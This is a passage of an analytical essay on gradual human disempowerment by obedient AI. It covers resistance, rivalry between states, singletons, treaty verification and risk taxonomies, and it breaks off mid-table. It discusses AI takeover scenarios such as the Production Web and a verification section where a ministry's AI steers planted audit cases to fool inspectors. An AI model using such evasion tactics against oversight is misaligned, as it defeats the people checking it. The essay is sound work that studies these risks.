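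Jedlička's mechanisms don't all favour the public. Lock-in can preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one, and attachment to AI companions could lead millions of voters to oppose any limit on them. Differences between countries might help less than he expects. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power. Jedlička accepts much of this. He says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He claims that many futures are possible, and that disempowerment can be one of them.

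A more serious difficulty is that resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people resisting. Studios agreed to limits on AI because they needed Hollywood writers' scripts. The textile workers had less success, as the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. English farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 did better, and in some counties farmers were slow to bring the machines back. But the labourers relied on night-time raids and arson, which a state with obedient AI surveillance could probably stop.

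This is why anticipation matters so much in Jedlička's account. If people act on what they expect, they can use strikes, votes and refusals while these still work. The social singularity is therefore his best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, as long as it comes early enough.

### Erosion against repair

A toy model can combine the two views. Let *H* be the public's influence, where 1 is what it has today and 0 is none. Each year, erosion removes a fraction *e* of whatever is left. People push back harder when they have lost more, but they also need influence in order to push back, so they recover *rH*(1 − *H*) a year, where *r* measures how effective resistance is. Then

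yearly change in *H* = *rH*(1 − *H*) − *eH*

If *r* is larger than *e*, influence settles at 1 − *e*/*r*. Otherwise it dwindles towards zero.

If *r* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.05, the public ends up with 75% of its present influence, which is a loss but not a catastrophe. If AI spreads twice as fast and *e* rises to 0.1, the public ends up with 50%. If AI then makes strikes and protests half as effective, *r* falls to 0.1 and the public eventually loses all its influence, even if people are as angry as ever. Influence isn't really a single number, but the model helps clarify the dispute over *r*. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat *r* as zero. The best reply is that *r* is well above zero now and will fall as people become less necessary.

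### Employees who want the option to slow down

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how well resistance works while people are still needed. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because competition keeps each company and country from slowing on its own. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

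This is the nearest thing so far to the early reaction that Jedlička describes, since the signatories were responding to the expected automation of AI research. Its practical effect is less clear. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, on 30 November Amodei delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous development. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." But the companies also had alarming test results to respond to, so these moves may have had little to do with the letter.

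A company's restraint can also depend on its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

If Congress did what Amodei wants, officials would gain a power over companies, and the public would share in it only as far as it can influence those officials. The signatories got a hearing partly because their employers can't yet build AI without them, and they were worried about the automation of the work that gives them this leverage.

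### Texas and the data centres

Texans had a more direct effect. Democrats and Republicans had spent 2026 fighting local data centre projects that they feared would strain the grid, pollute the air and use scarce water. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's electricity grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection. No project would move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott, who was up for re-election in November, had said in 2025 that Texas would be the epicentre of AI development, and Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called the order a "striking reversal".

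*Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that industry leaders praised the audit while policy watchers doubted that it would do much to curb growth. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Scripps News) reported that a month later two advocacy groups noticed some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies submit paper applications for staff to review. This is a small but clear case of outsiders pushing a state to return automated work to people, although the automation was only a filing system.

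Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and permits resumed before anyone outside had seen the findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause on grid connections seems to have lasted longer, since National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. The connection queue contained requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand, though ERCOT had placed only 66 gigawatts in its top tier.

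Texans changed their governor's policy and then their governor, but in between, officials decided what to audit, what to publish and when to start again. Data centres need land, water and electricity in places where people live and vote, so residents can obstruct them even if the companies need none of their labour. That leverage could outlast the leverage people have as workers. But companies can build in another state, and stopping a data centre to get cheaper electricity doesn't give people back any of the decisions that firms and ministries have handed to AI.

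### Money and votes

The national elections tested whether companies can turn wealth into political power. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million from AI interests and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

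Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated as favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress are much friendlier to data centres than Democrats are, and they did badly in general. Nobody can say how many seats they lost over the issue without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

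The elections still count against a strong version of the claim that economic power easily becomes political power, but their effect on policy is less clear. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, against 2% who think it is too slow. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. As in the trading country, a majority is not getting the slowdown it wants, but here the main obstacle is the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, a constitutional rule much older than AI.

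### Voluntary checks and audits

The federal government has meanwhile preferred voluntary arrangements. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation of AI, and that developers let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. These examinations inform some officials but do very little for the public, because citizens can't require them or act on the findings.

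Laws that require audits could do more, if companies have to publish the results and somebody enforces the requirement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit for bias. But when researchers checked 391 employers in the law's first year, only 18 had posted one. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software. An audit law that works this way leaves influence with firms and lets officials claim they have dealt with the problem.

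### Evidence that correction is winning

Under this model, it would help to measure how fast people lose decisions and how fast they get them back. For the first, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, how complex laws become, and how much AI contributes to lobbying. CBS News quotes Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who argues that measuring isn't enough. She wants companies to keep people involved at fixed steps of the work, which she calls "strategic friction".

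Few people have proposed ways to measure recovery. One could track how often an institution takes a decision back from AI after the public demands it, how long this takes, and whether people still make that decision several years later. The Texas agency's return to paper applications would count as a correction if its staff were still reviewing them in 2029, but not if the automated system came back once press coverage faded.

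Another useful test is whether a restriction lasts when it is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people will try to get round it. A pause of a few months cost Texas fairly little. If Hinojosa introduces a moratorium and keeps it while tens of billions of dollars go to neighbouring states, that would be much better evidence that voters can keep a restriction in place despite competition. If she abandons it for the finance minister's reasons, that would be evidence for gradual disempowerment.

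It also matters who resists successfully. When AI researchers or screenwriters win, they show what people can do while employers need them. Victories by people whose work hardly anyone needs, such as retired residents who stop a project through the courts or a planning vote, would be a better sign for the future. If such victories become more common as automation spreads, the public is probably regaining influence faster than it is losing it. If only people with scarce skills keep winning, the public's influence will likely shrink as fewer skills remain scarce.

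## One power, many powers, and powers bound by agreement

If a moratorium on data centres becomes too expensive for Texas, it is probably because companies can build in Oklahoma instead. The finance minister in the trading country gave up her plan because firms could move next door. Much of the case for gradual disempowerment depends on rivalry between governments, which raises the question of how much of it would remain under a single world government, or if governments had signed a treaty they could enforce on one another.

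### Many rival powers

Jedlička relied on the image of an invention as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, responded to this image in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He agreed that technology only opens the door, but said that military and economic competition forces people through it.

Dafoe had made the academic version of this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), stressing that the answer depends on scale. A single village or country can refuse a technology for a long time, but its refusal may barely show in the pattern across many countries over a century. Jedlička could therefore be right about what a country can do this decade, and Dafoe about which countries will still matter later.

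The cost of refusing depends on how much faster the rival grows. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One requires people to approve important decisions and grows 5% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows 10%. The last column of the table shows the share of output the slower country must spend on its armed forces to match the military budget of a rival that spends 2%.

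| Years | Slower country's economy | Rival's economy | Rival's size relative to slower country | Military share needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 40 | 7 | 45 | 6.4 | 13% |
| 60 | 19 | 304 | 16 | 33% |

Both growth rates are far above the roughly 2% typical of rich countries today, so the table describes an AI boom. The slower country does well by ordinary standards, since its people are almost three times richer after 20 years. It can also keep trading with its rival. Law & Liberty's *Hayekian Sifting* makes the standard point that a society which is worse at producing everything can still gain by selling what it makes least inefficiently. But a country can't spend a third of its output on defence for long in peacetime, so it will eventually have to grow faster or depend on somebody else's goodwill.

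It also matters whether keeping people in charge lowers a country's output once or slows its growth. Suppose a country keeps human judges, police officers and soldiers, which uses up a tenth of its output, but lets AI run its factories and laboratories. It grows at 10% a year like its rival and stays 10% smaller. A country that keeps people in charge of research and investment grows more slowly, and after 20 years it is 61% smaller. So a country could probably afford to keep people in the jobs where their refusals matter most, but it would find it much harder to keep them in charge of what its economy builds.

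The gap could also be small. If requiring human approval lowers annual growth by only half a percentage point, the rival's economy is about 10% larger after 20 years, a difference few governments would notice in a crisis.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* discusses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that any shift in power between the United States and China would depend mainly on which country spreads AI through its economy more successfully over many decades. If he is right, a rule that slows the adoption of AI in every office would weaken a country more than one that slows its leading laboratories. But the country would lose power slowly enough for its government to negotiate or change its mind.

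Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, but its nuclear weapons still deter an invasion. A slower country with a secure deterrent could likewise fall far behind without being conquered, though it would have less say over trade, technical standards and anything else that powers decide by bargaining.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pressure more generally in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Kulveit and colleagues quote their claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A technology that seems beneficial can therefore leave people worse off if it helps unequal societies compete more than it helps equal ones.

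For example, suppose a state survives only if it is at least 80% as strong as its strongest rival. Open societies have a strength of 100 and closed ones 90, so both survive. A new technology then raises open societies to 130 and closed ones to 200. Every society is now stronger, and people in the open ones are probably richer. But an open society now needs a strength of 160 to survive, so it has to close itself or find protection.

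*Technological Change and the International System* provides the most direct evidence that the number of powers matters. It examined how states adopted technology over the past two hundred years and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread across more states. Changes in that spread seemed to come before changes in adoption, and policies to promote technology were related to worries about foreign competition. This supports the idea that a world of many powers would automate faster than a world dominated by one. But the distribution of power between states changed only a handful of times in that period, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Voting, schooling and trade unions also spread during those two centuries, so fast adoption didn't by itself take influence away from ordinary people.

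### When the more humane state won

Rivalry has selected between ways of running a society before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other kinds of organisation in Europe partly because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and that this also made them better at war. Standard weights have little to do with how a ruler treats people, so this sort of selection could favour a kind state or a cruel one.

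Competition between powers has sometimes favoured the one that treated people better. The Confederacy went to war in 1861 to protect slavery. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people escaped to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, so the Confederacy lost workers and its enemy gained soldiers. East Germany lost roughly 3 million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, including many doctors and engineers whom it could not easily replace.

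Other societies lost to invaders. Poland adopted a constitution in May 1791 that gave townspeople political rights and put peasants under the protection of the law. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had outlawed killing in war for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived by ship, many with guns. The Moriori met, decided to keep their law and offered to share the islands. The newcomers killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

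Distance had protected the Moriori until people with a ship and guns wanted their land. Poland's reforms might have made it stronger in time, but its neighbours didn't wait. The Union and West Germany benefited because people wanted to leave the other side and were valuable when they arrived, an advantage that neither the Moriori nor Poland could use. A fully automated East Germany could have let its doctors leave, so it wouldn't have needed a wall.

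This weakens the more hopeful view in Law & Liberty, which suggests that firms in states more conducive to human flourishing are likely to capture more markets. That has often been true, largely because healthy, educated and free people have been more productive. If machines do the work, how a state treats its people stops affecting the price of what its firms sell. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) makes a similar point about democracy, treating it as a historical exception that arose under unusual conditions and may not outlast them.

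According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the share of the world's people who live in democracies has fallen from nearly 50% in 2016 to a little more than 25%. It is easy to read too much into this fall, because a large part of it probably comes from India, which holds more than a sixth of the world's people and which the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research project, reclassified as an autocracy. Still, the fall happened while every large state needed its workers and taxpayers, so rivalry between states seems unlikely to protect democracy better once that need is gone.

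### One power

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) contains the best-known argument that a singleton could prevent this kind of loss. It describes a future in which some minds spend time on the things that make life worth living, while others put everything into working and multiplying. If the second kind grows faster, the first could gradually disappear, even as technology and intelligence go on improving. No single group can stop this, because any resources it uses to protect the good life make it less competitive. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could work, by changing which ways of living are rewarded. A world government might, for instance, tax the pure competitors and subsidise everybody else.

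Bostrom had described a slow catastrophe of this sort two years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning that it could unfold over a relatively long time and that early choices may still determine whether it happens.

His argument carries over to AI that obeys its principals. A world government that kept people in charge and grew at 5% would still have an economy 2.7 times larger after 20 years, and no rival would have one 2.5 times larger than that. Keeping people in control would reduce wealth but not safety. A world finance minister could slow automation in every country at once, and both hammer-makers could keep their reviewers. The benefit of a world government is smaller if Shulman is right that preserving human values takes very few resources even under intense competition, but his argument applies better to preserving values than to consulting people, which is slow.

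A single government with the power to slow automation may not want to. Of the three reasons Kulveit and colleagues list for states to adopt AI, only geopolitical competition requires a rival. The other two, administrative efficiency and the promise of more control, also apply to a single government. AI officials that work as intended would increase a ruler's control because they don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. This may appeal even more to a ruler with no foreign enemies, who has only domestic ones to worry about.

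Competition also continues inside a single power. Firms still compete for customers, government offices for budgets, and their directors for promotion. Suppose a world government ranks its forty regional permit offices by speed and cost. One director stops letting staff read the applications, rises to the top of the ranking and gets a bigger job. The other 39 directors learn from this without being ordered to do anything. Unlike the town with the hammer factory, the government could enforce a ban on the practice everywhere, but it would first have to notice the problem and care about it.

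A world state might have little reason to care about its people, since it could live on taxes from automated firms and rely on machines for force and administration, just as a national state could. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's view that outside competition drives states to extract more from their people. It argues that leaders compete with rivals at home and try to maximise their resources however much outside pressure they face. On that account, a world ruler would still extract resources from the public, but would no longer face the foreign wars that used to make rulers bargain with it.

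Outside pressure has protected people in other ways too. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled, and Brandenburg and England welcomed their skills. East Germans could watch West German television and see what their government wasn't providing. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, that governments have usually faced competition at larger scales. He proposes judging governance by how much people like it, how well it does its job and how well it adapts. Adaptation looks like the hardest of the three for a state with no neighbours to copy, lose to or compare its policies with.

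Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a rough analogy. After they unified the country around 1600, they restricted foreign contact and the making of guns, and Japan had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace. People who had lived through the earlier civil wars had good reason to accept this. But peasants had very little say in government, and the system lasted until American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed its weakness. A world government that excluded its people from power would have no foreign rival to challenge it in this way.

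One power is not necessarily worse than many. A world republic with real elections, divided powers and human police could use its freedom from rivals to protect all of them. But it would have to keep these institutions for their own sake after it no longer needed people, a condition Norway's institutions have never faced. A single world government would have only one chance to do this, whereas in a world of many powers a few states might fail while others succeeded, and people might be able to move.

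### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty could let several powers slow down together without a world government. Its members might agree, for example, that a person must decide each arrest, each prosecution and each use of lethal force, and that people must approve large public investments. The difficulty is finding out whether the other members comply.

Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Advanced chips are also fairly easy to count because few places can make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* notes that even the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and on factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia. Large data centres need so much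 electricity that they are hard to hide.

Delegating decisions to AI leaves no such object for an inspector to examine. An inspector who visits a police ministry may find a thousand officers signing arrest warrants drafted by an AI. To learn whether the officers are deciding anything, she has to know how long they spend on each case, what information they see, how often they disagree with the AI, and how disagreeing affects their careers. Even if the ministry satisfied her, it could tell its officers a month later to stop reading the files, without changing any building or machine. Inspecting the servers wouldn't settle the question either, because the same server can translate tourist leaflets and select people for arrest.

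The inspector could test the officers instead. Suppose she secretly adds 20 faulty cases to the normal workload, and officers who really read the files catch 80% of such faults while officers who just sign catch 5%. If she sets the pass mark at 12, an office whose officers read the files passes about 99% of the time, and one whose officers just sign almost never does. The test takes little effort and shows that the problem isn't hopeless. But the ministry can order its obedient AI to guess which cases the inspector planted and send them to the one officer who still reads carefully. The inspector's own AI would try to make the faulty cases look ordinary, and nobody knows which side would win.

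Obedient AI also makes it less likely that a defector will expose cheating. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. A government that needs fewer people to cheat has fewer potential defectors. In an automated ministry, perhaps only a dozen trusted people would need to know that the human review is fake.

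Governments could limit computing power instead, since they can count chips. This would cap the total amount of AI a country runs, but its government would still choose how to use it. It might choose surveillance over hospitals, and then the cap would do little to protect people's influence.

Existing agreements fall far short of this. The 2024 understanding between American and Chinese leaders that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons comes closest to limiting delegation, but it has no inspections. In September 2026 Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue and the channel would both help in a crisis, and the trust they build might lead to further agreements, but neither commits a government to keep people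 in any job.

Much of the wider discussion of treaties also concerns a different danger. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on systems that could outperform people at every cognitive task and on the power they would give whoever controlled them. A ban on building such systems would be easier to verify than a limit on delegation, because training them takes a great many chips. It would also slow gradual disempowerment, but a ministry could still hand its decisions to existing models.

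### When an agreement becomes a singleton

An agreement also has to survive a member leaving. Suppose 20 countries with economies of equal size sign, and one leaves and grows at 10% a year while the others stay at 5%. Its economy would take about 63 years to match the other 19 combined, so they would have plenty of time to cut off its trade or threaten harsher measures. If full automation let it grow by 60% a year while they managed 10%, it would match them in under eight years. The faster AI can make an economy grow, the sooner the members have to detect a breach and the harder they have to respond.

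An agreement that could do this would need inspectors in every ministry, the means to punish any country, and members willing to act before a country that quit became too strong. Such an agreement would move the world towards a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which needn't be a world government. A treaty that covered only delegation would be a partial singleton, with many independent powers under it that were free to disagree about everything else.

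So the agreement has some of the same dangers as a single power. Its inspectors would know every government's secrets, and somebody who captured the inspectorate could use it in a coup. To limit this danger, the members could give the inspectorate only the power to inspect and publish, and punish violators themselves. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked a little like this, since members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But few companies made those chemicals and fairly cheap substitutes soon appeared, whereas nobody has a similar substitute for letting a machine decide in a second.

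*The Philadelphian system*, an article on the early United States, describes a more ambitious compromise. It argues that states can form a "negarchy", which lies between anarchy, in which nobody restrains them, and hierarchy, in which somebody rules them. Its example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The Union is attractive here because it was meant to guard against despotism at home as well as war between its members. The federal army was tiny and the states kept their own militias, so no president could easily have conquered them.

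The example also shows how such a union can fail. The states could agree only by protecting slavery, and the Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped. The bargain held for decades partly because it ignored the interests of millions of people who had no vote on it, and its breakdown led to a civil war. A treaty on AI could likewise ignore the interests of most of the people it affected if they had no influence over the governments that signed it. It might preserve a rule that a person must approve each arrest, even if every such person answered to a dictator.

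### The case for dispersed power

Some people would rather accept the harms of rivalry than risk a world authority being captured. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made an influential case for this view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He worries that attempts to make AI safe could put enormous power in a few hands, and he proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better protection against hackers and pandemics. If defence is easy, communities can be safe without a ruler strong enough to protect them all. He calls the approach "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration.

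In the growth table, the slower-growing country had to spend 33% of its output after 60 years to match its rival's armed forces. If defence cost a tenth as much as attack, it would need about 3%, which many countries already spend. Kinder and slower-growing societies could then survive for generations beside much larger neighbours, and people could compare the results and move. Cheaper defence is probably the best answer to MacInnes and colleagues, because it lowers the strength a society needs to survive.

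But military competition is only one way that rivalry leads people to hand decisions to machines. A cheap missile shield wouldn't stop firms from moving abroad, customers from buying cheaper goods, or a rival's entertainment from crossing the border. The drones and firewalls that protect a dictator from his neighbours may protect him just as well from citizens who might have good reasons to oppose him.

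Dispersing power inside countries has its own problems. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises groups that want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators towards the communities it affects most, arguing that their analysis and remedies both have fatal flaws. The forty towns that competed for hammer factories had plenty of local authority, and the firms used it to play them against each other. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, describe free societies as keeping to a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They think artificial general intelligence could push a society out on either side, towards a "despotic Leviathan" with powerful surveillance or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its legitimacy to private groups with better AI. Dispersing power is a good safeguard against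 a despotic state but may hasten an absent one.

Advocates of dispersed power are right that an authority strong enough to prevent every race would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. That is a reason to make the authority as narrow as possible, so that capturing it is worth less. Buterin himself suggested something like this in January 2025, as a fallback if milder measures weren't enough. Industrial AI chips would run only if several international bodies signed an approval each week, which would let those bodies cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Someone who captured these bodies could switch the chips off but couldn't use them to command anybody. A shutdown is poorly suited to preventing gradual disempowerment, since a ministry could keep delegating to whatever systems were still running, but it would give governments time to bargain, which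 the finance minister never had.

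## What this means for sorting futures by the number of powers

Buterin's proposal for weekly approval of the world's AI chips makes sense only if several bodies have to agree, so it belongs to a world of many powers. More generally, writers on advanced AI often sort possible futures by the number of powers. The trading country complicates this approach, because its people lose their influence in a world that many readers would count among the better ones.

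### What the schemes are for

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* opens with a small table that sorts futures by polarity and by the speed of take-off, the period in which AI overtakes people and pulls away. Critch filled in only the two multipolar cells because his stories are about worlds with several AI-enabled superpowers. The table shows what his post covers and contains no argument that either unipolar or multipolar futures are safer. He asked readers not to concentrate on speed, since he thinks the processes he describes can arise at any speed.

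People who compare stories of AI takeover usually also sort them by alignment. Three variables distinguish seven well-known stories: whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and which unwanted goals the systems pursue. In the Production Web, for example, change is slow and many systems pursue only output. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is also slow and has many systems, but their goals are closer to what people want. Systems with cruder goals would probably cause visible accidents sooner, so people would get more warning but less time to act on it. Polarity here means the number of AI systems that end up in control, not the number of governments.

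*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts risks by how a catastrophe builds up. A decisive risk comes from one superintelligent system that reaches every part of society and keeps gaining strength. An accumulative risk comes from many AI systems that each damage a few parts of society, until a shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. In the paper's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. An American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, with separate technology and finance, make matters worse but are only one of many weaknesses.

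She thinks decisive risks call for central control of AI development, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. The trading country fits her accumulative type only loosely, because it never collapses and its shops and power supply keep running.

Critch and Russell (2023) sort risks by accountability in *TASRA*. They ask a series of questions about the people who created an AI technology, and the first "no" determines the type of risk.

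| Question about the AI's creators | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group primarily accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

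If every answer is yes, the type is state weaponisation. The Production Web falls under diffusion of responsibility, as does the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies cut the value of the American stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes.

This scheme has a category for harm that nobody in particular caused, which fits the trading country. But it sorts harms by facts about the AI's creators, and the country's trouble comes from how people use AI. If fifty companies wrote the management software that its firms rely on, the trouble falls under "diffusion of responsibility". If one well-meaning company wrote all of it, the trouble falls under "worse than expected", although the finance minister is in the same position in both cases.

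Any scheme for sorting futures involves a trade-off between completeness and simplicity. According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing lists of AI risks, many lists try to cover everything and let one risk fall under several headings, while others stay simple and leave things out. A scheme that sorts futures by one or two questions is simple, so it will probably leave something out.

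### A failure among the successes

Sorting futures only by the number of powers and whether their AIs are aligned gives four kinds of world. One power with misaligned AI is the classic takeover. Many powers with misaligned AI is the world of the Production Web. One power with aligned AI might be a utopia or a dictatorship, so most readers would want to know more. Many powers with aligned AI looks like the best of the four, because it has neither a rogue AI nor a world dictator. The trading country is in this group.

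The takeover comparisons would leave the country out, because takeover means that AI systems with goals people don't want make the most important decisions. That is reasonable for a list of takeovers, but it would be a mistake to assume that everything left off the list has gone well.

Asking a third question, "aligned with whom?", would identify some of these cases, such as the hammer town, where the AIs obeyed the firms and the residents were harmed. It would miss a country where every resident also has a loyal assistant but still can't slow anything down. Identifying that case requires asking whether people in general can still change what happens.

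### Polarity on four tests

Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be worthless. Sorting all AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would leave none out, but nobody would learn anything from it. They say a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting futures by polarity should be tested on both counts, and also on whether it separates good outcomes from bad ones and whether it captures change over time.

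Sorting futures by the number of powers is a poor way to separate good ones from bad ones. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The number of powers can also change without affecting most people's lives. Bostrom would not call a world government a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth, so a settlement on Mars could turn a unipolar world into a multipolar one by declaring independence.

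Human influence passes this test easily, but partly because it is so close to the outcome itself. A doctor who sorted patients by whether they will live would separate them perfectly without helping any of them. Human influence also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Swiss voters have about as much direct influence over their state as any public in the world, and in 2009 they banned new minarets. The country's Muslim minority had too few votes to stop the ban.

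Polarity does better at predicting which failure to expect. Races, wars and firms that threaten to move are more of a worry when there are many rivals, and someone capturing power is more of a worry when there is only one. But polarity is a poor guide to failures inside a country. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a free program to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal, and the police, who use the same program, arrest more of the unemployed. Each arrest makes the next prediction worse for people like them. Part of the population loses its economic and legal standing although nobody planned it, and this could happen as easily under one government as under twenty.

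Knowing the number of powers helps only a few people decide what to do. A foreign minister who wants to slow automation needs to know whether there are rivals to persuade. A town councillor or union official can't change the number of powers, and the reforms they can make, such as keeping human police officers who have time to refuse an order, would be worthwhile whatever the number is. The number does affect how long such reforms would survive. Sorting futures this way can also mislead, since someone who blames rivalry for gradual disempowerment might help build a world government that won't need its people either.

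The number of powers is least useful for tracking change over time. In 1815 Europe had five great powers: Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia. In 1914 it had the same five, with Germany in Prussia's place, and perhaps Italy as a sixth. The number barely changed in that time, but Russia freed its serfs, France and Germany gave nearly all adult men the vote, and the share of British men who could vote rose from a small minority to about 60%.

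More recent cases look similar. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped to produce democracies after two generations. South Korea's dictatorship gave way in 1987, when the world still had the same two superpowers as when the country was founded. In 1989 Poles, Czechs and East Germans won back a say in their own governments, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. There, people gained influence before the number of powers changed, and their gain helped to cause that change.

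Influence could fall just as quietly. In the toy model of erosion and repair, suppose both rates are 0.1. The public then has half its present influence left after 10 years and a fifth after 40, and there could be twenty powers on every day of those 40 years. In the fastest of Critch's stories, powerful AI systems even agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, one for each group, to avoid fighting. This fixes the number of powers for good, and humanity dies out anyway. (Those systems don't obey people, but obedient ones could draw the same borders for their principals.)

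### Six worlds

The six worlds below differ in the number of powers and in whether people have influence. In each, every AI obeys its principal. People have influence if the public in general, not only a few, can still change what the economy, culture and states do.

| | The public has influence | The public has little influence |
|---|---|---|
| One power | **World republic.** Everyone elects a world parliament. It bans automated arrests, and firms have nowhere else to go. | **Comfortable empire.** Thirty officials run the world through machines. Everyone has a flat and a doctor. A petition gets a polite reply within a second and changes nothing. |
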